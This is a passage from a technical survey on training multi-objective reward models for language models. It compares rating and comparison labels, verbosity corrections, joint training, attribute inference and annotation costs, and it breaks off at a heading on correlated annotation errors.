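### Weighing the outputs

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues combined three of their reward model's five outputs into a "goodness" score:

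goodness = 0.65·helpfulness + 0.8·correctness + 0.45·coherence

They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on the prompts of RewardBench, a test for reward models.

This formula doesn't use the verbosity score, so the score can help only indirectly. Learning to predict verbosity might lead the shared network to represent length separately from quality. But training still fits the helpfulness output to the annotators' helpfulness scores, so if annotators gave long responses an extra half point, the model will learn to do the same. Wang and colleagues cite the verbosity score as one reason their reward models did well on RewardBench. The four models they compared were trained on different datasets, though, and the one trained on the original *HelpSteer*, which also includes verbosity scores, did worst.

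ArmoRM, the reward model from Wang, Xiong and colleagues, uses the score more directly. They found that most of their 19 outputs were strongly correlated with verbosity, and so subtracted some of it from each:

adjusted output = output − λ·verbosity

They set λ separately for each output so that the adjusted output was uncorrelated with verbosity across *UltraFeedback*. Suppose λ is 0.5, one response has a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.9, and another has 0.7 and 0.4. Subtracting λ times verbosity from helpfulness gives adjusted scores of 0.35 and 0.50, so the less verbose response ranks higher.

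This is the best version of the verbosity argument, because the developer can see the correction and change it. But removing the correlation entirely probably goes too far. The *HelpSteer* paper suggests that people may prefer longer responses because they contain more relevant information, in which case the correction penalizes a real merit. A developer could also make the same correction with a character count, which is free. Both *HelpSteer* papers measure the verbosity of their finished models that way. Paying annotators to score verbosity is worthwhile only where length is a poor measure of detail, as in a long answer that repeats itself.

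After the correction, ArmoRM's small network sets the weights for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained this network with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of comparisons, some of which other researchers had converted from ratings. So ArmoRM uses ratings to define the objectives but still relies on comparisons to determine how much each one counts.

### Combining datasets with a masked loss

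ArmoRM's training data resembles a table with one row per response and 19 columns, in which most cells are empty. A *HelpSteer* response has five scores, while a *BeaverTails* response is only marked safe or unsafe. The average response has values in about three of the 19 columns, based on the dataset sizes that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list. Filling the empty cells with zeros would train the model to rate every *BeaverTails* response as incoherent, and keeping only complete rows would leave no data.

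A masked loss skips the gaps. Let m1 be 1 if the response has a score for the first attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the others:

loss = [m1·(r1(y) − score1)² + … + mK·(rK(y) − scoreK)²] / (m1 + … + mK)

Suppose there are three attributes and a response has scores of 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the third, but no score on the second. If the model predicts 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025, and the prediction of 0.9 has no effect. Dividing by the number of scores keeps a response with five scores from counting five times as much as a response with one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also convert all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 before merging datasets.

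Masking makes the data usable but doesn't supply the missing judgements. ArmoRM's training adjusts only the final linear layer, so it amounts to 19 separate regressions on the same features, each using only the rows with a score in its column. The verbosity output is trained only on about 35,000 *HelpSteer* responses, roughly 6% of the data, and is then used to score all other responses. The safety output is trained only on *BeaverTails*, where every prompt is meant to provoke a harmful response. Merged ratings therefore bring back the extrapolation problem of layout (a).

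*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a masked loss to the same collection, which it counts as 569,000 samples. The model starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into 19 scores. Repeating this gives a spread of possible scores for a response instead of a single prediction. The network also receives the mask as an input, which marks the attributes that have labels. The mask marks at most five attributes in training but all 19 when the model scores a new response, so scoring always uses a mask that never occurred in training. This may do little harm, since the model did better than ArmoRM on average across the benchmarks in the paper.

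Wang, He and colleagues average all the attributes equally to get a single reward. Verbosity is one of the attributes, so a more verbose response gets a slightly higher reward, other things being equal. A verbosity score in the data protects against a bias towards length only if the developer uses it for that purpose.

### What the attribute list leaves out

Having an annotator give five scores in one reading saves effort only if the developer knows in advance which five attributes to ask about. *HelpSteer* was created because Open Assistant's attributes did not suit NVIDIA's purposes, and correctness scores could not be derived from scores for creativity and humour.

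Wang and colleagues don't claim that their list of attributes is complete. In a regression on *HelpSteer*, the four specific attributes accounted for 73% of the variation in overall helpfulness. The other 27% may come from qualities that weren't on the form, or from noise in scores that rest on one person's judgement. The helpfulness score offers some protection because an unlisted quality can still raise or lower it, but the developer then learns no more about that quality than an overall preference would have shown.

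A fixed list also suits some prompts better than others. Wang and colleagues point out that creativity is valuable in a story and useless in a classification task, yet annotators fill in the same form for both. Attributes can also become less useful over time, as coherence had by the time of *HelpSteer2*, because nearly every response was coherent. Wang, He and colleagues criticise earlier multi-objective reward models for requiring a fixed list of attributes, but the multi-attribute version of their own model uses the list from ArmoRM.

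Per-objective labels have the same limitation, since a harmlessness comparison can't be turned into an honesty comparison. But ratings lose more when an attribute is added later, because they save effort by having annotators judge every attribute in one reading, and a new attribute requires them to reread the old responses.

### What a score of 3 means

Regression treats a 3 from one annotator as equal to a 3 from any other. Wang, Xiong and colleagues avoided this assumption across datasets by giving ArmoRM separate outputs for *HelpSteer*'s helpfulness and *UltraFeedback*'s helpfulness, because different judges had followed different instructions. But *HelpSteer*'s 200 annotators were also different judges, even though they shared guidelines. Only one of them rated each response, so nobody can tell whether a low score came from a harsh annotator or a poor response.

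*HelpSteer2* reduces the problem by having several annotators each rate both responses to a prompt, so a harsh annotator does not distort the comparison between the two. Harshness can still distort comparisons between responses to different prompts when different people rated them.

Some annotators disagree about more than how harshly to score. Wang, He and colleagues examined HelpSteer2-Disagreements, a set of repeated ratings that may not be typical of *HelpSteer2* as a whole. For 43% of the responses, the helpfulness scores were at least 2 points apart on a scale from 0 to 4, and 24% of the responses had both low and high scores. If two annotators give a response 1 and two give it 4, the regression target is 2.5, a score none of them chose.

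Their own model can instead predict a distribution of scores with more than one peak. It did so for 63% of the responses that received both low and high helpfulness scores, but also for 38% of those on which annotators differed by at most one point, so its peaks are only a rough guide to human disagreement.

Comparisons produce such disagreements too. In MultiPref, a dataset with several comparisons of each pair, annotators took opposite sides on helpfulness for 43% of the pairs. On harmlessness, they agreed completely for 87%, perhaps because few of the responses were harmful. In either format, how much annotators disagree seems to depend heavily on the attribute.

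The meaning of a score can also shift between two datasets from the same company. Responses in *HelpSteer2* are on average three times as long as those in *HelpSteer*, but the average verbosity score rose only from 1.5 to 2.0. The prompts differ too, so annotators may have judged detail against what each task required, or against the other responses they had seen. When Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM models with the newer scores, they got better responses by requesting a verbosity of 2 than by requesting the 4 they had used before. A developer who combined the two datasets' verbosity scores would be mixing two scales.

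## The case for overall preferences with attributes inferred afterwards

Some researchers think good attribute labels are too scarce to be the main source of training data. They would collect overall preferences, which are plentiful, and obtain the attributes another way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that the quality controls behind *HelpSteer2* would be hard to repeat far beyond its roughly 20,000 responses. AI annotators have rated many more responses, including about 240,000 in *UltraFeedback*, but a reward model trained on these ratings can inherit the annotator's biases.

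Zhang and colleagues also point out that a small model, Gemma 2B, learned more from the human ratings in *HelpSteer2* than from the AI ratings in *UltraFeedback*. It picked the better response in 55.8% of RewardBench pairs after training on *HelpSteer2*, and in 50.6% after training on *UltraFeedback*. But the larger Mistral 7B did better with *UltraFeedback*, at 76.3%, than with *HelpSteer2*, at 66.0%. Plentiful AI ratings can evidently be useful, so the scarcity argument is strongest for attributes that AI annotators judge badly.

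Overall preferences can also be collected for free, as votes on websites. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar et al., 2025) suggests that these votes may also be more honest. A paid annotator asked to compare two suggestions for relaxing television may choose *Planet Earth* over *Love Island* because it sounds more respectable. An overall preference from any source can also reflect any quality of a response, including those nobody thought to put on a rating form.

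### What NVIDIA collected after *HelpSteer2*

NVIDIA moved towards overall preferences in its later datasets. The HelpSteer2-Preference release added them to *HelpSteer2*'s ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a larger dataset of 40,476 response pairs, with overall preferences as the labels. Its annotators chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't declare a tie.

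As with *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues had at least three people judge each pair and kept the three judgements that agreed best. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in any other language they judged.

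The paper's stated reasons for collecting new data are quality and variety. People now use language models for harder tasks and in many languages, while most public preference datasets contain only English and few use specialists. Neither reason is a criticism of attribute ratings, so the dataset is weak evidence that NVIDIA found them inadequate. It is presumably easier to ask thousands of people one question than to get them all to use five rating scales in the same way. The written justifications may also preserve some information about attributes, although an annotator who mentions only accuracy hasn't judged the other attributes.

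### Training on preferences and ratings together

Zhang and colleagues use plentiful comparisons to make up for scarce ratings. Their reward model uses one shared network to output an overall reward r0 and scores r1 to rK for K attributes. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on r0 and the squared-error loss on the attribute scores, each averaged over its own dataset. The two datasets can contain entirely different prompts and responses. After training, a developer can use r0 alone, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both.

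Ratings and comparisons should each help with the other's weakness. The ratings should make the network less likely to confuse length with quality, as supporters of verbosity scores hope. The comparisons add to the few responses that have ratings, so the network learns more about what distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues support this with two theorems. The first gives a lower bound on the average attribute output:

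average of r1(y), …, rK(y) ≥ c·r0(y) − ε

where c and ε are constants. It assumes that attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference. Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 0.4. A response with an overall reward of 2 then has an average attribute output of at least 0.6, and a response with a reward of 1 has an average of at least 0.1. The second response could still have the higher average, because 0.1 is only a minimum.

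The size of ε matters more. The proof splits each attribute output into a multiple of r0 and a remainder, and ε limits how large the remainder can be. But multi-objective training needs that remainder, because it is the part of an attribute score that overall preference doesn't predict. The guarantee is therefore tight only when the attributes are nearly copies of overall preference.

The second theorem concerns random error. Both kinds of label carry information about the shared network, so using both narrows the range of networks that fit the data. This reasoning applies when bias is negligible. If a halo effect raises every score of a fluent response, extra labels with the same bias will make the model more consistent without making it more accurate.

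In the experiments, adding comparisons improved the attribute outputs in all four settings. The table gives the share of RewardBench pairs in which the average of these outputs was higher for the better response.

| Model | Ratings | Comparisons added | Ratings alone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | *UltraFeedback* | 400,000 | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 2B | *HelpSteer2* | 40,000 | 55.8% | 65.4% |
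| Mistral 7B | *UltraFeedback* | 400,000 | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B | *HelpSteer2* | 40,000 | 66.0% | 79.9% |

Ratings helped the overall reward too. With 40,000 comparisons, Gemma's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.0% when *HelpSteer2* was added.

The joint models had more data than the models they beat, which alone could explain the gains. In a smaller experiment that addresses this, Zhang and colleagues turned a dataset's own ratings into comparisons and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on both, without adding new judgements. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.8% with *HelpSteer2* and from 50.0% to 56.3% with *UltraFeedback*. The preference loss seems to help even without extra data, though guessing would score 50%.

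The paper's abstract also claims that a 7-billion-parameter model outperforms one with 70 billion. The smaller model scored 89.0 on RewardBench and the larger one 88.8, but the smaller model was trained on 40,000 comparisons in addition to the *HelpSteer2* ratings that both used. More impressively, an 8-billion-parameter version equalled ArmoRM's score of 90.4 with about 20,000 rated responses, compared with about 585,000 for ArmoRM.

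Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to improve a language model's responses, and scored the results with a larger preference model that they treated as ground truth. In one test, they generated up to 405 responses to a prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of responses grew, the results eventually got worse with a Gemma reward model trained only on comparisons, but kept improving with the joint model.

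All these tests measure overall preference. None of them checks whether the correctness output tracks correctness, and it may not. When Mistral 7B learned from *HelpSteer2* and comparisons together, its largest gain was on the safety pairs, from 54.3% to 83.6%, although *HelpSteer2* has no harmlessness score. The attribute outputs presumably came to reflect some of the overall preference for safe responses. That helps a developer who wants to pick the better response, but it may make the outputs worse for tracing a Pareto front, because a helpfulness output that drops when a response is unsafe no longer measures helpfulness alone.

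### Attribute labels from other models

A developer can also have a language model produce the attribute labels. Li and colleagues chose 19 attributes: nine of style, such as formality, humour and sarcasm, and ten human values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and security. They had a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rewrite Reddit comments at different levels of one attribute, keeping the meaning and the other attributes the same. Two versions of a comment form a pair whose label is known in advance, because the model wrote one to be, for example, more formal. For each attribute, they then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

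These are per-objective labels that need no annotator, and they avoid a problem with natural text, where formal comments also tend to be long and polite. But they depend on the rewriting model changing only one attribute. For example, a model asked to make "That movie sucked" more formal might write "The film was disappointing", which is also more polite. A formality predictor trained on many such pairs would partly learn politeness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly validate the learned attributes with human annotations.

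Li and colleagues then train a preference model to learn how much each attribute matters in each community. The model takes a post and a comment, combines the 19 predictors' internal representations using weights that depend on the text, and predicts which of two comments got more net votes. During training, they remove the predictors' input more and more often so that the finished model can work without the predictors.

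Across 45 communities, the model was right 84.9% of the time, and a version without attributes 83.7%. The paper's headline gain of 46.6% is relative to GPT-4o, which scored 57.9%. Information about when comments were posted made a bigger difference than attributes, evidently because votes reflect timing as well as quality. This information accounts for most of the gap between the version without attributes and a plain preference model, which scored 80.9%.

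The attribute weights look plausible. Verbosity has a high weight in a forum where historians answer questions, and sarcasm has a high weight in a forum for stories of malicious compliance. But the weights are always positive and add up to one, so a high weight doesn't show whether the community rewards or punishes the attribute. That requires another measurement, such as the correlation between the attribute and votes. For verbosity, this correlation was 0.12 in the history forum and −0.06 in a forum for animated images.

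Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper method in *MetaAligner*, scoring the responses in HH-RLHF with existing public reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Most of these labels were new because each pair had a human label for only one objective.

The scores become training data for a model that edits other models' responses. For each pair, Yang and colleagues list the objectives on which each response is better, then train the editing model to turn the worse response into the better one for those objectives. A discordant pair therefore gives two examples, one in each direction. With the serial-killer pair, to improve harmlessness the model would have to turn the full answer into the refusal, and to improve helpfulness it would have to turn the refusal into the full answer.

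GPT-4 compared the edited responses with those in the dataset. For responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, editing raised the share that GPT-4 preferred by 25 percentage points on harmlessness, 27 on helpfulness and 21 on humour. The user can also name an objective absent from the training data. Adding "readable" to the instructions raised the win rate on readability by 17.5 points, although adding "fair" later lowered it. The editing model's understanding of such objectives comes only from what its base model had already learned about the words, and the results are tested only against GPT-4's interpretation of them.

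Existing reward models have their own flaws, such as the bias towards short replies in Lee and colleagues' humour classifier. Using such models as annotators can also introduce the extrapolation errors of layout (a) into the training data, where they are harder to notice.

### Splitting preferences into components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to avoid attribute labels almost entirely. They use a network that represents each response as a list of numbers (2,048 for Gemma 2B). For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected response's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward.

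Some of the directions match recognisable attributes. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 on several categories of preference, with at least 80 examples in each. One direction picked the more humorous response 96.4% of the time, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 69.0%. Choosing the best of 100 directions after seeing the results inflates the accuracy, but not by enough to explain this result, since the best of 100 random guessers would typically score about 64% on 80 examples.

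However, the directions depend little on the annotators' choices. The calculation multiplies each difference by itself, so swapping the preferred and rejected responses has no effect. The labels do affect the average difference, but centring the data, as the method assumes, subtracts that average. The analysis finds the main ways in which responses differ, which need not be the reasons people chose them. Preferences affect the result mainly through the weights and, if the network was already a reward model, through the network.

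Luo and colleagues set the weights for an attribute using a few labelled comparisons, five per attribute in one test and 15 in another. Each direction gets a weight proportional to e^(−loss) on those examples, so a direction with a loss of 0.2 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a loss of 1.2. With five examples, Gemma's average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. But random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having labelled examples and many directions to choose from. With a larger Llama model, the components accounted for a larger share of the gain. Accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.1%, and the better of two sets of random directions reached 87.5%.

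### Why choices alone do not identify attributes

The main objection to this approach is that overall preferences don't determine which attribute caused a choice. Suppose one developer believes that annotators weight correctness at 0.8 and detail at 0.2, and another believes the reverse. The table shows what each would predict under the Bradley-Terry model. A positive gap means the first response scores higher.

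| Pair | Correctness gap | Detail gap | First preferred, if correctness has 0.8 | First preferred, if detail has 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | +2 | −2 | 77% | 23% |

A dataset of pairs like the first three fits both beliefs equally well, however large it is. Only pairs like the discordant one can distinguish between them. A model trained without such pairs may learn to favor detail, and further training will then reward long, wrong answers.

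Discordant pairs solve the problem only if somebody has scored the attributes. Otherwise the developer can redefine the attributes and adjust the weights so that the reward stays the same. Suppose the true reward is 0.8·helpfulness + 0.2·harmlessness. Let S be the sum of the two attributes and D be helpfulness minus harmlessness. The reward is also 0.5·S + 0.3·D. Both formulas give every response the same reward, so comparisons between responses can't show that helpfulness is a more natural attribute than S.

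Pooling different people's choices hides more information. If half the annotators care only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness, they will split evenly on the serial-killer pair, just as they would if everyone were undecided. To distinguish the two cases, a developer has to know who made which choice.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* shows the problem in practice. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on its English comparisons and another on its multilingual ones, then tested both on RM-Bench, which includes versions of the same responses in different styles. When both responses were concise, the models picked the correct one 84.6% and 84.7% of the time. When the wrong response was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. Specially constructed pairs were needed to reveal that the English model relied far more on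 length.

The code comparisons had a similar problem, because annotators had to combine correctness, comments and coding style into one judgement. A reward model trained only on these comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding problems of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts, while a model trained on the science and mathematics comparisons scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the style criteria may be responsible for the lower score, but style and correctness can't be separated in the labels.

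Each method in this section therefore gets its attributes from somewhere other than the overall preferences:

| Method | What defines the attributes | What sets their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | Human or AI ratings | Equal weights, or a network fitted to overall preferences |
| PrefPalette | Rewrites by a large language model | Reddit votes |
| MetaAligner | Existing reward models, or a name in the instructions | Nothing; the user lists the objectives |
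| Component analysis | 5 or 15 labelled comparisons per attribute | The same comparisons |

Supporters can reply that this outside information may be small and cheap to collect, as the five labelled comparisons suggest. They can also point out that ratings are incomplete too, since an annotator who gives the serial-killer answer a 4 for helpfulness and a 0 for harmlessness hasn't indicated which score should take priority. Somebody still has to choose between the responses, which is why even ArmoRM needed comparisons.

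## What each kind of label costs

Collecting several judgements in one sitting saves repeated reading, and the time saved can be estimated with a simple model. Let N be the number of response pairs labelled on each objective, k the number of objectives, R the time an annotator takes to read a prompt and two responses, and J the time to make one judgement about them.

In layout (a), where each objective has its own prompts and responses, annotators read k sets of N pairs and make one judgement on each pair:

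cost = kN(R + J)

If one annotator instead makes all k judgements about a pair in one sitting,

cost = N(R + kJ)

With 10,000 pairs, five objectives, three minutes to read each pair and half a minute per judgement, layout (a) takes 5 × 10,000 × 3.5 = 175,000 minutes, or about 2,917 hours. Labelling all five objectives in one sitting takes 10,000 × 5.5 = 55,000 minutes, or about 917 hours. The reading and judging times are illustrative. The ratio of the first total to the second depends on them, ranging from 1 if reading takes no time to 5 if judging takes no time.

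Layout (b), where annotators compare the same pair once for each objective, can take either number of hours. The *BeaverTails* annotators ranked responses for helpfulness and harmlessness in one sitting, so the formula with the lower total applies to them. If the developer gives each objective to a different annotator, all five have to read the pair, and the total is again 2,917 hours. In that time, annotators can produce one label each for 50,000 different pairs under layout (a), or five labels each for 10,000 pairs under layout (b).

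Rating a pair takes longer than making five comparisons in one sitting, because it needs two scores on every attribute. At half a minute per score, each pair takes eight minutes, for a total of 1,333 hours. Overall preferences need only one judgement per pair and take 583 hours. Zhang and colleagues consider attribute labels harder to collect but give no timings. In this model, most of the time spent on an overall preference goes to reading, so dropping the attributes saves less time than one might expect.

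### How long annotators take

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who compared two long responses to a difficult question about a document. Choosing the better response took 419 seconds on average. The task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, when annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each.

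If scoring five attributes added the same 36 seconds to a comparison, one sitting would take 455 seconds and five separate comparisons 2,095, or 4.6 times as long. But 36 seconds seems too short for annotators to highlight about ten passages per pair and tick nearly four reasons for each, so they probably did much of this while reading. They also marked only what they noticed, whereas a rating form requires them to score every attribute, including those they hadn't thought about.

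Judging took a larger share of the time in an earlier project. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected QA-Feedback, the question-answering dataset on which Zhou and colleagues later tested MODPO. Workers spent about six minutes per question on either of two tasks:

- marking three kinds of error in one answer, finding any missing information in the source passages, and writing a corrected answer;
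- comparing four answers to the same question, which gave six comparisons.

The comparison task therefore produced one label per minute, while the error task produced one annotated answer in six minutes. The error task also included rewriting the answer and gave several judgements about it, so we can't conclude that detailed labels cost six times as much. The times do suggest that J varies a great deal. Reference answers in this dataset average only about 65 words, so workers presumably spent most of the six minutes checking facts and writing, whereas judging verbosity would take seconds.

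Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per question on both tasks, or $16.50 an hour. At that rate, the 2,917 hours of separate labelling would cost about $48,000 and the 917 hours of single-sitting labelling about $15,000. These figures cover crowdworkers' pay in 2023 but not recruitment, training or a labelling company's fees. Annotators with degrees or software experience, such as those who worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, presumably cost considerably more.

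### Do comparisons become too numerous?

Wang and colleagues' cost argument for *HelpSteer* was that the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of ratings as responses are added to a prompt. For each attribute, n responses require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons or n ratings. With five attributes, two responses need 5 comparisons or 10 ratings, so comparing takes fewer judgements, but four responses need 30 comparisons or 20 ratings.

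But annotators don't have to compare every pair. If A beats B and B beats C, a consistent annotator would also prefer A to C. The table shows the number of comparisons that is always enough for a complete ranking if the annotator is consistent and the order of comparisons is well chosen.

| Responses per prompt | Ratings per attribute | Comparisons of every pair | Comparisons for a full ranking |
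|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 16 |

A developer who doesn't need a full ranking can ask for even fewer comparisons. For example, three are enough to find the best of four responses.

The quadratic growth also applies only to the number of judgements, because an annotator who sees all four responses together reads each one once. The *BeaverTails* annotators ranked several responses this way, and Wu and colleagues' workers compared all six pairs from four short answers in about six minutes. The growth would matter most if a different person judged each pair, since annotators would then read each of the four responses three times. It doesn't arise in *HelpSteer2*, where responses come in pairs and there is only one comparison to make.

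### What quality control adds

In the model so far, one annotator's judgement is enough. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators, roughly five times as many as for *HelpSteer*. Each response received 3.41 annotations on average, where an annotation is one person's scores on all five attributes. If that average holds for the 21,362 responses in the final dataset, annotators gave them 21,362 × 3.41 × 5 ≈ 364,000 scores.

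The whole project took more work than that, because Wang and colleagues and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations. The dataset uses three annotations per response, about 64,000 in total. If these are half of those collected, annotators made about 128,000, containing some 641,000 scores. Combining three people's scores into one gives about 107,000 final scores, or one for roughly every six collected.

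Two of the rules account for less than half of the exclusions. Keeping only the three annotations that agreed best, out of an average of 3.41, discards about 12% of annotations. Wang and colleagues also removed about 10% of the samples because annotators still disagreed strongly about helpfulness. Most of the other exclusions presumably came from failed reviews and from annotators whom Scale AI no longer trusted.

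Reviewing adds more work. Each *HelpSteer2* annotation went through at least two human reviews, as in *HelpSteer*. A reviewer has to read the response to check its scores properly, so the reviews may have taken as long as the annotation itself.

Multiplying the earlier totals by six gives 17,500 hours for separate labels and 5,500 for labels collected in one sitting. The ratio changes only if one method needs more checking than the other. A form with five scales is harder to learn than a single question, so joint labelling may well lose more annotations. With the illustrative times, though, it takes less time than separate labelling unless it needs more than about 3.2 times as many annotations per usable label.

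Separate labels let a developer check attributes more selectively. The extra annotators for disputed *HelpSteer2* responses scored all five attributes. A developer could instead ask them only about helpfulness, which in the model takes 3.5 minutes per pair instead of 5.5. A developer could also do this after a first round of joint labelling.

### AI annotators

Providers of AI annotators charge for reading as input and for judging as output, which includes the model's written reasoning. They charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and output tokens cost several times more than input tokens.

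*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares scoring each attribute in a separate call with scoring all attributes in one call. Three fast, low-priced language models scored 1,021 texts from seven benchmarks both ways. Scoring attributes separately took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

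Gemini's bill was $11.52 with joint calls, of which $8.74 was for output. Separate calls raised it to $20.59, adding $5.45 for input and $3.61 for output. Output made up most of both bills because the model reasons about each attribute and explains its verdict in both setups.

In one benchmark, the models scored 90 responses sampled from *HelpSteer2* on the four attributes other than helpfulness. The table scales the cost of this scoring up to 20,000 responses, or 10,000 pairs.

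| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One call per attribute | One call for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $36 | $19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | $72 | $53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $322 | $160 |

DeepSeek costs more than Luna despite its lower list prices, partly because it writes far more reasoning and partly because the service Rao and Callison-Burch used to access it charged more than list price.

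Asking about all the attributes at once therefore saves at most about $160 here, whereas it saved about $33,000 on five objectives in the example with human annotators. Stronger models cost more, but the saving would still be only about $170 with GPT-5.6 Terra, whose list prices are ten times Luna's, if it used as many tokens. A developer who thinks separate calls give better labels has little financial reason to avoid them.

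Discounts for repeated input narrow the gap further. Providers charge less for text at the start of a request if they have recently processed it, and Luna's price for such text is a tenth of the usual price. Without this discount, separate calls to Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as joint calls. The discount covered little more than the shared instructions, because each request named the attribute before showing the response. Putting the response before the attribute should extend the discount to the response too.

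A developer can also shorten the annotator's output. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had their AI annotator give scores without reasoning. This raised its speed from 800 samples an hour to about 12,000, and its scores agreed slightly better with existing preferences. Shorter output lowers the total cost but makes reading the input a larger share of it, so the ratio of the cost of separate calls to that of a joint call rises towards the number of attributes.

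Jev, a newer model that its makers call a "decision model", judges all the attributes in one request and returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Input tokens cost $0.042 per million and output is free, so scoring the 20,000 responses would cost about a dollar.

### Labelling fewer pairs

Every formula above is proportional to N, so a developer can also save money by labelling only the most useful pairs. Melikidze and colleagues generated responses to each prompt with 30 open models. A set of small reward models predicted how good each response was, and the spread of their predictions indicated their uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two responses per prompt, and an AI annotator scored both on the four *UltraFeedback* attributes in separate calls. The response with the higher average became the preferred one. After each batch of 64 prompts, the reward models trained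 on the new labels.

The paper's two new selection rules favour pairs in which one response looks much better than the other. Language models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by *UltraFeedback*'s rule. This result is the basis for the paper's claim to need as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. *UltraFeedback*'s rule also requires scores for four responses per prompt, while the new rules require two, so using 10,000 pairs reduces the number of scored responses from 240,000 to 20,000. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, or about a third fewer.

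The savings apply only to annotation. In these experiments, generating all the responses took about as much computing time as scoring them. In practical use, the annotator would score only two of the 30 responses per prompt, so generation would take about 15 times as much computing time as annotation. That is not worthwhile if AI labels cost a fraction of a cent, but it could be for human labels at about a dollar each.

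Large quality gaps may also be the wrong target for multi-objective training, which depends on discordant pairs. With one of the new rules, the preferred responses averaged 4.75 out of 5 and the others 1.97. A response that averages 4.75 on four attributes must score at least 4 on each, so a response averaging 1.97 could beat it on an attribute only by scoring above 4 there and close to 1 on the other three. Discordant pairs are probably rare in this data. Vu and colleagues' method suits multi-objective training better because it chooses an objective along with each pair.

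*ActiveUltraFeedback* also tested a rule that needs no annotator. The rule pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model in the same family and treats the large model's response as better. For DPO, these pairs worked slightly better than pairs chosen by the new rules, but they trained a much worse reward model than random pairs did. They also contain no information about separate attributes.

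### When each layout is cheapest

When most pairs are informative on most objectives, human annotators usually spend the least time per useful label if they compare each pair on all objectives in one sitting. With the illustrative times, five comparisons in one sitting take 1.1 minutes each, and a comparison collected separately takes 3.5 minutes. Even if choosing prompts for each objective made every separate label useful, one sitting would still take less time per useful label as long as more than 31% of its labels were useful.

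Layout (a) does better with two objectives, because sharing the reading saves less. The threshold then rises to 57%. On ordinary requests, perhaps every helpfulness comparison is useful but only one harmlessness comparison in 20, which makes about 52% of the labels useful and separate datasets slightly cheaper. They are cheaper still if somebody has already published a suitable dataset for one of the objectives, as Anthropic had when Meta built its safety reward model.

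Labeling time also depends on how well a developer can predict which objectives it will need. For 10,000 pairs, adding a fifth comparison to a planned session takes 83 hours, while returning to the same pairs later takes 583 hours. Collecting the extra label up front therefore saves time on average if the chance of needing it is more than one in seven.

When one of five objectives requires a specialist, mixing the two kinds of label can be cheapest. Generalists make the other four judgements in one sitting, and the specialist makes the fifth separately. This requires an extra reading, but it costs less than having the specialist make all five judgements once the specialist earns more than 2.5 times as much as a generalist.

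Developers save the most money with overall preferences they can get for free, such as website votes. If they have to pay for overall preferences, they save less when they also need some attribute labels. For example, labelling 10,000 pairs with overall preferences and another 2,000 pairs on five objectives would take 767 hours, compared with 917 hours for labelling all 10,000 pairs on five objectives.

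Layout (b) with a different human annotator for each objective is never the cheapest option. It takes 2,000 extra hours, but it would prevent one person's general impression from affecting all five labels on a pair. Separate calls for each attribute to the low-priced AI annotators above would cost at most a few hundred dollars in total.

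## How correlated annotation errors arise and what they hide

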